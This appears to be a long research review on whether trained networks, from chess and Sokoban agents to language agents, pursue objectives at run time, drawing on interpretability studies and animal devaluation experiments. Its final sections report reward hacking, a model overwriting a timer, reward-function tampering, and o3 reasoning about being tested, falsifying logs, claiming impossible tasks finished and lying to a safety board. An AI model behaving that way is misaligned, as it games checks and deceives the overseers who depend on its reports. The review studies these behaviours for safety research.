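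Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They broke its activity into thousands of interpretable parts and identified the 100 that most affected each of its two top-ranked moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%. When the network strongly favored one move, they overlapped by less than 2%, and the parts supporting one move had little effect on those supporting the other. The network therefore seems to compute its support for each move separately and in parallel, leaving most of the comparison to the final step. A search that uses what it learns about one move to decide which to examine next would probably not process the moves so separately.

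One of their positions also shows that this is far from a reliable search. White could checkmate immediately, but the network gave the checkmate a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 92%. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would have found it with or without that pawn.

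### A right answer that the network does not play

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the chess result most relevant to the role of objectives. The paper takes the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and applies its final output step to the activity after each layer, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the network played a different one.

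The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Future moves were present in its activity and affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers shifted towards safe play. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Altering the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats led it to solve 72% of the puzzles, but it also failed some other puzzles that it had previously solved.

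Sandmann and colleagues then checked whether the training objective had caused the errors. Leela's policy output is trained to match how often the engine's search visits each move. They ran the training search on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move, so the objective would have rewarded the correct answer if the positions had come up in training. The amortization gap probably arose because they never did, and the network relied instead on a preference that works well in ordinary games.

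In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output gave a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network had chosen. A simple program that compared those two numbers would nearly always have preferred the correct move. The same weights therefore contain a good estimate of winning and a policy that chose moves the estimate rated lower, so finding a representation of an objective in a network doesn't show that the network's choices follow it. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of a chess transformer that simulates players of different skill, likewise distinguishes between the information a probe can read from the network and the information the network uses to choose its moves.

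Look-ahead also does not prove that a network has a run-time objective. A network could trace a sequence of moves because such sequences helped predict the move the search ranked highest, without any state that represents winning. None of these studies changed what counts as a good result to test whether the network would then choose a different line of play.

### The same evidence, different decisions

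Chess networks learn mostly from one kind of training signal, so they can't be used to compare the effects of different objectives. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) allows that comparison in transformers whose actions determine what information they receive next. In its experiment on agentic in-context learning, rewards for the final outcome produced more far-sighted networks than rewards for each step.

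In each task, the transformer guesses a hidden answer. Until its budget runs out, it can first consult tools that give clues, each with a stated reliability and cost. The network's input includes the clues but never its reward. Some networks were rewarded only for the final guess, minus the cost of the tools they had used, while others were rewarded for the immediate progress from each clue.

The researchers collected 1,024 situations in which the two rules that best matched these networks recommend different actions. One rule is a full planner, and the other is a short-sighted rule that values a clue as if the network had to answer right after getting it. Networks trained on the outcome agreed with the planner in 89% of the situations and with the short-sighted rule in 8%. Networks trained on immediate progress agreed with the planner in 11% and with the short-sighted rule in 87%.

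The two groups of networks tracked the evidence about equally well, so they differed in how they used it. To measure the tracking, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read from each network how likely each possible answer was, given the clues so far. The errors were 0.021 for the outcome-trained networks and 0.024 for the others, on a scale where about 1 means the probe has learned nothing. Both groups were also about equally accurate at updating these probabilities after a new clue.

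Another test raised the number of clues a network could still request from two to four but kept the evidence and the available actions the same. The outcome-trained networks shifted about 19 percentage points of probability to different actions, close to the planner's 20. The networks trained on immediate progress shifted about 2 points, because the number of later requests doesn't matter to a system that looks only one clue ahead.

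The numerical size of the rewards mattered less than how they ranked the actions. Wu and colleagues gave a third group a reward at every step, designed so that the best actions overall were the same as under the outcome reward. This group agreed with the planner in 88% of the 1,024 situations, almost as often as the outcome-trained group. In a further series, they gradually gave each action more credit for later progress. The networks switched from the short-sighted rule to the planner's choices at about the point where the reward began to favor those choices in most of the test situations.

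The same contrast appeared when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, was fine-tuned on tasks described in ordinary language. It persisted when the descriptions were reworded.

Training on an objective can give a network a rule for using evidence without making the network represent the objective. For example, a network trained on immediate progress may have learned something like "ask for another clue if it would help more than asking would hurt". The network can follow that rule without any state that represents reward.

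The experiment doesn't rule out such a state. The outcome-trained networks may calculate the value of future clues, or they may have learned directly how the number of remaining requests should affect their choice. To tell which, researchers would need to find the relevant state inside the network and change it, as some have tried with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

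## What a Sokoban-playing network kept of its reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Two overlapping groups of researchers have studied the insides of small networks that learned this game from reward alone. One group traced the calculation in enough detail to ask whether the trained network still uses individual parts of the reward when it acts.

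### The network and its reward

The levels have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight floor. The network uses a 2019 design called DRC. It is recurrent, so it carries information from one move to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. In a single pass, a number mostly affects only its own square and the neighboring ones.

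Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent neural network to play Sokoban for two billion steps on 900,000 levels (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*). Training was model-free, and the developers programmed no search. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and it lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

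Training encouraged the network to finish quickly through both the step penalty and a discount, which multiplied the value of later rewards by 0.97 per step. In a level that takes 30 moves, the median for the training levels, one extra move lowers the value of the final 10 points, as seen from the start, by about 0.12. The penalty for that extra move, discounted in the same way, subtracts only about 0.04.

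The step penalty did affect what the network learned. The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level. This incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step but gives the network more passes to compute. When Taufeeque and colleagues held the player still for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared, and the network solved 81% of medium-difficulty levels instead of 77%. They then trained new networks that could also choose to do nothing, with a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the networks stood still instead of circling.

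### Plans that form before the player moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own network of the same design, with a step penalty of only 0.01. They then used probes to predict its future moves from its current activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side.

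The probes worked well even though each used the activity at only one square. The researchers measured them with the F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every case and raises no false alarms. In the middle layer, the box probe scored above 0.91 for each of the four directions. A probe given only the square's contents scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

The predictions for the whole board together form paths from boxes to targets, and these paths change before the player acts on them. In one level, a path first followed the obvious route, which was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, a box's path switched to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the paths became better predictions of its later actions.

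To test whether the paths affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target. Without any edits, the network took the short route. The researchers then added to its activity the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

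The edits worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the player's routes and 56% to 81% for the boxes' routes, depending on the layer. Random patterns of similar size worked in at most 34% of cases for the player and 32% for the boxes. Similar edits also helped the network solve some levels that it otherwise always failed by blocking a corridor too early. The routes the network represents therefore influence its moves. But the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on targets, so the experiment doesn't show how the network represents the route's purpose.

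Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the trained network to teams of AI agents that had no access to the web or the original findings. Chung had also worked on the original study. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings and did best on those that came from probes. They did not discover that the network builds its paths from both ends. Bush and colleagues had supported that finding mainly with examples, and the better evidence for it comes from the weights.

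### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and worked out much of its method. They found that 59 of the channels, which they named path channels, store intended moves. In a channel for "box right", for example, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store a plan in which one box crosses a square going right and another later crosses it going down.

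Weights close to the input detect boxes and targets in the picture of the board and activate the first pieces of path, which are squares that lead away from each box and squares that lead into each target. Other weights extend these pieces one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

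Walls stop a path by adding negative numbers. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative numbers back along a path that has hit a wall, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went up a corridor, turned and hit a wall. It then faded back to the last junction, and a new path took the other branch. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at points where a path was about to fade. The edit stopped the path from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 49% in the channels for the next few moves, where negative numbers also have other uses.

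If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other, and usually only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within about two steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

Two further tests support this account. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves, leaving only what the network could work out from the latest positions. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more of them.

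In the second test, the researchers overwrote channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the network choose a different move.

| Channels overwritten | How often the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Paths of boxes and player | 88.1% |
| Paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Paths of player only | 53.2% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Next move, copied across the board | 99.7% |

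The score for the player's paths is low partly because these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All four had path channels for near and later moves and weights that extended paths in both directions, and most showed the same competition between directions, so the method is not peculiar to one training run. But all five networks have the same design, which suits a calculation that spreads from square to square, and a transformer might learn a quite different method.

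### Targets and the step cost

The trained network treats the targets and the step cost differently. It uses the targets every time it plans. Its paths either start at a target or grow toward one and stop there. Walls also influence the route, as the printed score influenced play in Amidar, but only a target marks where a box should end up. The targets are in different places in each level, so the network can't have learned fixed destinations. Bush and colleagues also found that their network formed plans in levels with more boxes and targets than it had met in training. In the terms used earlier, the network consults the objective of getting boxes onto target squares.

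The step cost has no such role. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a path in the path channels doesn't reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow by about one square per pass, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other.

They tested this explanation in a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, except for the last two squares of each. Both paths then reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher numbers, and the network chose it. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter. A planner that subtracted 0.1 for each step would have taken the shorter route both times. This was only one specially built level, but it separates a route's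 length from how quickly it connects, which almost always go together in ordinary play.

Like Leela's chess network, the network has a value output that estimates the total reward still to come, including the step cost. The training procedure uses this estimate, and Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the output computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. But the moves come from the policy output, and nothing suggests that the network compares value estimates before choosing a path. The finding is therefore only that the process that selects paths does not use the step cost. Other parts of the network could still contain traces of it. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels, and they noted that one square in another channel may track value or elapsed time.

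Training rewarded the network for putting boxes on targets and for being quick, but the trained network checks only the first when it acts. Its bias toward short routes is amortized, meaning it is built into how paths grow and compete.

It is less certain how much of the preference for short routes comes from the step cost. The discount also rewarded speed, and by the calculation above it mattered more than the step cost at the start of a typical level. The design may also contribute, because short paths tend to connect first in any network that grows paths one square at a time. Bush and colleagues' network took the shorter route by default with a step cost a tenth as large. The experiment with a smaller penalty for waiting shows that the step cost affected whether networks circled or stood still, but it did not test their choice of route. Researchers could settle the question by training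 the same design with no step cost and no discount to see whether it still prefers short routes.

### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is an agentic mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Their 2024 forum post, *Pacing outside the box*, had already presented the network as the first clear-cut example, mainly because it solved more levels when it had more time. One reader asked how they knew that it used the extra time to search rather than just to extract more complex features from the board. The team's 2024 paper was more cautious than the post and reported, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had found plans, but no value attached to each plan and no comparison between them.

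The 2025 study answers much of that objection. The network develops alternative paths, weakens those that run into walls, and selects among the rest by the strength of their activity. The researchers argue that this strength works like a value function, since it spreads along a path and determines which path survives. The interventions show that the surviving path controls the network's moves. It seems fair to call this process a search, though an unusual one, because it works on pieces of path for each box separately and doesn't compare complete solutions to the level.

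The objective is harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent an objective function explicitly, and here the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score. A path can be strong because it is straight or because it connected early, and neither property has value in itself. The researchers' wording on this varies. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, lists "sort of a value function" among the findings, just above the claim to have a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The published version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describes the weights that extend paths as only part of a learned model of the game.

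An ordinary route-finding program raises the same difficulty. It can search outward from the start and the destination until the two searches meet, without computing how good a route is. Most people would say that it searches for a route to the destination, and that its objective lies partly in the destination it receives and partly in how it works. The Sokoban network resembles this program, so anyone who accepts the program as an optimizer should probably accept the network too. Requiring a separate objective function inside the system would rule out both.

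The network's objective is modest because the targets are visible in the input. It did not have to form its own goal, only to recognize the target squares and build paths to them. Researchers have found nothing in its path-selection process that represents reward itself, or the difference between the 1 point for placing a box and the 10 for finishing. The evidence supports the claim that the network plans to get boxes onto targets, but not that it plans to get reward. It also doesn't show whether the network would stop pushing boxes onto a target that had become worthless, because the targets remained the right places for the boxes in all of these experiments.

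## Changing what is valuable without retraining

Animal psychologists have long tested whether a behavior stops when its outcome becomes worthless. In their standard experiment, outcome devaluation, they lower the outcome's value without training the behavior any further.

### Rats that no longer want the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on the lever. After training, they gave one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing and a control group an aversion to the other food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal feel ill (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023, *Navigation through the complex world*).

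Both groups could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion to one of the foods, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson got the same result whether the rats received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session.

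If the lever had produced food during the test, a rat could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something disgusting. Because it produced none, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is now bad. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) gives two criteria for goal-directed behavior. The behavior must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A companion test checks the first criterion by making food arrive equally often with and without pressing. A goal-directed animal then presses less.

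### When pressing becomes a habit

Rats don't always pass the devaluation test. Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, while heavily trained rats kept pressing. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a long series of studies replicated this. Psychologists call the persistent behavior a habit, meaning that past rewards have reinforced it and it no longer depends on what the outcome is worth.

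Rats that keep pressing for a food may still dislike it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 experiment, rats that had learned to avoid sugar pellets pressed for them as much as other rats did when no pellets arrived, but pressed less than the others once pressing produced pellets again. The aversion was present throughout but did not affect pressing during the test without pellets.

Dickinson later argued that a rat's behavior becomes independent of the outcome when the rat stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. This happens as the rat settles into a steady rhythm, and the amount of training is not itself the cause. In support, Dickinson found that even brief training could produce a habit if pressing more brought little extra food. The same activity can therefore be goal-directed or habitual, depending on how the animal learned it.

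Later results are less consistent. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had completed at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol after devaluation, though individual rats differed. With people, researchers often devalue a snack by letting participants eat it until they want no more. One experiment found that three days of training made key presses for snacks habitual, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits in people, including attempts to repeat that result. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a newer method that did produce them.

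One animal can also show both kinds of control in the same task. After long training, the mice in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* kept pressing the lever for a devalued reward, but they checked the food tray less and licked less. So the test classifies individual behaviors rather than whole animals. The Sokoban network also combines the two kinds of control, since it uses the positions of the targets but has a built-in preference for short routes.

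### The corridor with worthless food

Dolan and Dayan link goal-directed control to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent plans, and habits to model-free learning, in which it relies on stored values or responses. In the five-cell corridor, the planner is a simple example of a model-based system and the table is a simple example of a model-free one.

Suppose the food in cell 1 falls in value from 1 to 0, and the agent in cell 3 learns this without going there. The planner now computes 0 for going left and 0.405 for going right to the water, so it turns right. The table's entry for cell 3 is still "left," so the agent using it turns left. The two agents made the same moves throughout training, but their first choices after the devaluation differ.

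A network that stores action values also goes left, because nothing has updated its stored value of 0.81. Failing the test therefore proves only that the choice doesn't depend on what the food is worth now. It doesn't prove that a network has no run-time objective, because this one still chooses by expected reward.

The agent has to find out that the value has changed, a condition that is easy to overlook with neural networks. A rat learns the food's new value by eating it and feeling ill. Rewriting the reward code does not affect a frozen network, so the experimenter has to change the network's inputs or internal representations. Researchers cannot run the test directly on the Sokoban networks because the picture of the board that these networks receive shows where the targets are but cannot show that one of them is worthless. They would first have to find an internal state that represents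 a target's value, if one exists.

### Stored visits and current rewards

An agent can pass the devaluation test without planning. The successor representation, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) review in *Predictive representations*, stores where each action tends to lead but not how good those places are. For each situation s, action a and place c, the agent stores the visits to c that it expects, with later visits counting for less:

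M(s, a, c) = E[γ·1(s₁ = c) + γ²·1(s₂ = c) + …]

Here 1(s₁ = c) is 1 if the agent is at c after one step and 0 otherwise. To choose, the agent multiplies each stored number by the current reward at that place and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c M(s, a, c) R(c)

Carvalho and colleagues begin discounting one step later, which scales every value by the same factor.

In the corridor, an agent that sets off left from cell 3 and keeps going reaches cell 1 after two steps, so the stored number for cell 1 is 0.9² = 0.81. The number for cell 5 after setting off right is also 0.81. If the food is worth 1 and the water 0.5, multiplying the stored numbers by these values gives 0.81 for left and 0.405 for right, so the agent goes left. If the food's value drops to 0, the products become 0 and 0.405, and the agent goes right without simulating any steps.

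The agent fails if the layout changes instead. Suppose the food keeps its value, but someone puts a wall between cells 1 and 2 and tells the agent. A planner with the new map would find no route to the food and go right. The original agent still has 0.81 stored for reaching cell 1, so it goes left until it has hit the wall enough times to correct that number.

| Agent | Food worth 1 | Food worth 0 | Food worth 1, behind a wall |
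|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Left | Right | Right |
| Successor representation | Left | Right | Left |
| Stored action values | Left | Left | Left |
| Table of moves | Left | Left | Left |

The second row depends on an assumption about what the agent does after its first step. In training, the best move from cell 4 was back toward the food, which was worth 0.9³ = 0.729 from there, against 0.45 for the water. If the agent had stored where its trained policy would take it, it would expect to end at the food even after a first step to the right, without visiting the water. After the devaluation, both directions would be worth 0, and it would have no reason to turn right. More generally, Carvalho and colleagues note that the stored visits belong to a particular policy, so the values just after a reward change are only a good first guess. One remedy they describe is to store visits for several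 policies, such as "keep left" and "keep right", and choose the action with the highest value under any of them.

People seem to rely partly on stored predictions of this kind. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) compared how people respond to changes in a task's rewards and to changes in its sequence of events. Someone who only planned would adjust equally well to both, and someone who relied only on habit would adjust to neither. In two experiments, participants adjusted their choices more readily when the rewards changed.

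Passing a devaluation test is therefore evidence that a choice depends on current values, but not that the system plans ahead. The successor agent uses an objective when it chooses, because changing the reward attached to a place changes its choice. Testing whether it also plans ahead requires changing the layout.

### Language agents without a task

A language agent is a language model that acts by issuing text commands, for example to search a shop's website. Its goal is given as text, so an experimenter can remove or replace the goal without changing the weights. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, using three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple experiments; and WebShop, where it buys products.

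The first test used 400 moments from the middle of real runs, with the task description replaced by "xxxx". The agent still saw its previous actions, its current surroundings and the available commands. Its instructions were to think, then either act or ask the user a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, and asked for the missing information in the rest. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, acted in more than 90% of responses in every environment.

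The agents were more likely to act when the next step was obvious. In ALFWorld, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In such situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted 28.9% of the time.

A model can pursue a goal without a task description, because the earlier actions came from runs with a real task and give clues to what it was. In one response, Qwen3.5-Plus, which had already clicked "grey" on a page selling curtains, noted that nobody had stated the user's goal. It reasoned that it would hardly have clicked "grey" unless the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions that it was missing requirements, but went ahead anyway. Since these models could recognize that information was missing, the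 result is better evidence of how readily they ask for it than of whether they use goals.

### Replacing the task

The second test is closer to devaluation. Liu and colleagues changed only the task in the prompt, choosing a new one that made the action recorded in the original run wrong. For example, if the original user wanted a blue shirt and the new one wants a red shirt, the recorded click on "blue" is now a mistake. They built 458 such cases, replaying the environment to check that the new task was still achievable, and measured how often a model produced the old action.

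The test covered seven open models at several points during fine-tuning on recorded runs. Before fine-tuning, the models rarely produced the old action. After 800 updates, they produced it more often in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.6% to 42.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell only for Qwen3-4B in WebShop, from 10.0% to 8.6%. Responses without a readable action counted as not repeating the old one, so part of the rise may reflect better formatting. But the rate also rose between update 20 and update 800 in the same 20 combinations.

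On a fixed set of prompts and responses, the models' average attention weight on the task description declined overall during fine-tuning, while the weight on the current observation increased. Attention weights determine how much each piece of the text contributes to the calculation at a later piece. By itself, the shift in weights is weak evidence, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because later parts of the text can carry information about the task forward. The replacement test doesn't have this weakness because it measures what the models do.

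Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model tested. After 200 updates, its rate of repeating the old action had risen from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld, from 0.5% to 2.6% in ScienceWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. Attention to the task had fallen in all three.

Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles the case of the red doors. In the recorded runs, the task and the situation always imply the same next action. A model can predict that action either by checking what the user asked for or by continuing the sequence it sees. Both methods reduce the loss, so nothing in the training data favors checking the task.

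Making the model write the task down first did not solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on runs in which every response began by restating the task, yet the model still repeated the old action more often as training went on. In one ALFWorld case, the model was holding a phone next to a drawer, and the new task was to put two phones in the safe. It restated this correctly, then put the phone in the drawer, which had been the right move for the old task. A correct statement of the goal in a model's written reasoning therefore doesn't show that the goal controls the next action. The model could have taken the phone out again, but the test measured only the next action.

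Their remedy changes the training objective. For each recorded response, it computes the ordinary loss L under the original task and again under a similar but different task, and takes the ratio

ρ = L_different / L_original

A high ratio means that the response is much harder to predict from the wrong task, so the model's prediction depends on the task. Training then minimizes

L_total = L_ordinary + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

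where ρ₀ is the ratio before fine-tuning. The penalty applies only when the model has become less sensitive to the task than it was at the start.

On types of task held out from training, the penalty raised the average success rate from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. In ScienceWorld, similar substitute tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 25.4% to 32.3%, but random ones left it at 24.7%, perhaps because the recorded response was already implausible under an unrelated task. The penalty also made Qwen3-8B repeat the old action less often. A related method for reinforcement learning cut Qwen3-4B's final rate of repeating the old action in WebShop from 34.8% to 28.4%, which is still nearly three times its rate before training.

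### What passing and failing leave open

A large enough table can pass any fixed set of these tests. Suppose the food and the water in the corridor can each have one of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent makes choices in three cells, so a table with 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 entries can contain the right move for every case. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a similar pair of tic-tac-toe players that play identically, though one works out the best move from the rules and the other looks it up.

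The larger table receives the food's value as an input, and its move depends on that value. But it uses the value as a label for finding an entry, much as the Amidar network may have used its printed score as a clock. If the food were worth 1.5, the table would have no entry, while the planner would compute with the new number. Tests with unfamiliar values or combinations are therefore more informative than tests that repeat changes seen in training. Such tests also soon make a complete table implausible, because with ten foods instead of two items, it would have to cover about 26 billion combinations of values for each cell.

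Some simple rules adapt well without representing a goal. One reader of the post gave the example of a maze-solving program that keeps its right hand on the wall. It works in any maze whose walls are all connected, so it would pass a test that changed the layout, but it would keep walking even if the exit became worthless.

A failure to change behavior after devaluation is at least as hard to interpret. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) points out that researchers usually infer a habit from finding no difference between the devalued group and the controls. An animal that is confused or forgetful, or that has trouble connecting what it knows with what it wants, produces the same result, even though a faulty goal-directed process controls its behavior. A planner in the corridor would likewise go left if nobody had told it about the food, or if it had never learned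 about the water to the right.

Psychologists deal with this by adding checks. Adams and Dickinson measured the strength of the aversions, and other researchers bring back the devalued food to see whether the animal then stops pressing. Heavily trained animals usually do, so they are able to stop. Balleine and Dezfouli report that damage to one brain region, the dorsolateral striatum, can keep heavily trained actions sensitive to the outcome's value. This is better evidence for a separate habit process than insensitivity alone, although they note that other explanations remain possible.

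The tests on language agents need similar checks. Liu and colleagues verified that each substitute task was achievable, but not that the tested model could achieve it. Qwen3-8B, trained on all three environments together, repeated the old action in 7.2% of its ALFWorld responses and gave the first move of a verified solution to the new task in only 13.3%. The rest could have been other sensible moves or mistakes. A model may drop the old action without taking up the new goal, or repeat it after understanding the goal but failing to work out what to do. Testing whether a language model is pursuing reward adds another difficulty, because the experimenter has to change what the model believes its grader will reward.

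## Whether language models act on beliefs about their grader

The Kangaroo and Sokoban networks started from random weights and were trained only on their games, so they had no information about the procedure training them. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of text, including papers about reward functions, stories of programs that cheated on tests, and descriptions of how companies grade their models. Before it receives any reward, it can write that a task's hidden tests probably check only the final output. If such reasoning leads to answers that score well, the policy gradient makes both the reasoning and the answers more likely.

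A training objective could also become a run-time objective if the model came to represent what earns reward and consulted that representation when choosing an answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A belief here is information that the model acts on as if it were true. A high score is not enough to show reward-seeking, since a model can also earn one through habit alone.

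### Specification gaming and the pursuit of reward

By 2025, language models often cheated on coding tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025) that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. One is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. The other is specification gaming, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. Turner regards almost all the cheating observed so far as specification gaming.

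The main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but tampering is only the most drastic way to pursue reward. A student who cares only about grades will usually study for the exam rather than break into the school's records. Turner acknowledges that there were no experimental data on less drastic reward optimization, in which a model chooses an action because it expects a reward for it.

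The boundary between the two behaviors isn't always clear. One reader of the essay cited a model that was supposed to speed up a function but instead overwrote the timer so that it always returned zero. Another reader considered the timer an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of it, but agreed that there are probably borderline cases.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins. That text includes the idea that clever AIs pursue reward, and the models may reproduce this stereotype. It also seems easy to make a language model prioritize reward deliberately, perhaps just by instructing it to.

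Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a reward optimizer. To refute this prediction, a model would have to prefer getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. The 2022 definition required only the preference. A model that reliably did whatever it believed its grader rewarded, but never tried to influence the reward signal, could therefore be a reward optimizer under the 2022 definition without refuting the prediction.

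A model's written reasoning can't settle the question, because the same sentence can have different explanations. If a model writes that it should do something to get a higher reward, it may, as Turner points out, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in the text it learned from. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### Reasoning about oversight during o3's training

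In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how this kind of reasoning developed in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training.

Alignment tests check for misconduct such as lying or sabotage. Over a stretch of training that included no alignment tasks, the share of responses to these tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, that share stayed at zero. But a broader category, which the researchers call metagaming, increased in both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. A critic objected that a model can't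 know what a prompt's author regards as outside the story, and one of the researchers agreed that the concept is loose.

Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The increase also depended on incentives. In one quiz, reasoning about evaluation became much more common over training when the instructions said that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment, but not when they said that scoring below it would.

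As far as Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed, however, successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments during this period. Reasoning about graders can therefore grow without much successful cheating to reinforce it, perhaps because working out what a grader checks also helps with honest work. More of this reasoning also didn't always change what the model did. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier answers, it reasoned increasingly about oversight but ended up lying about as often as at the start.

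Later alignment training had very different effects in different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |
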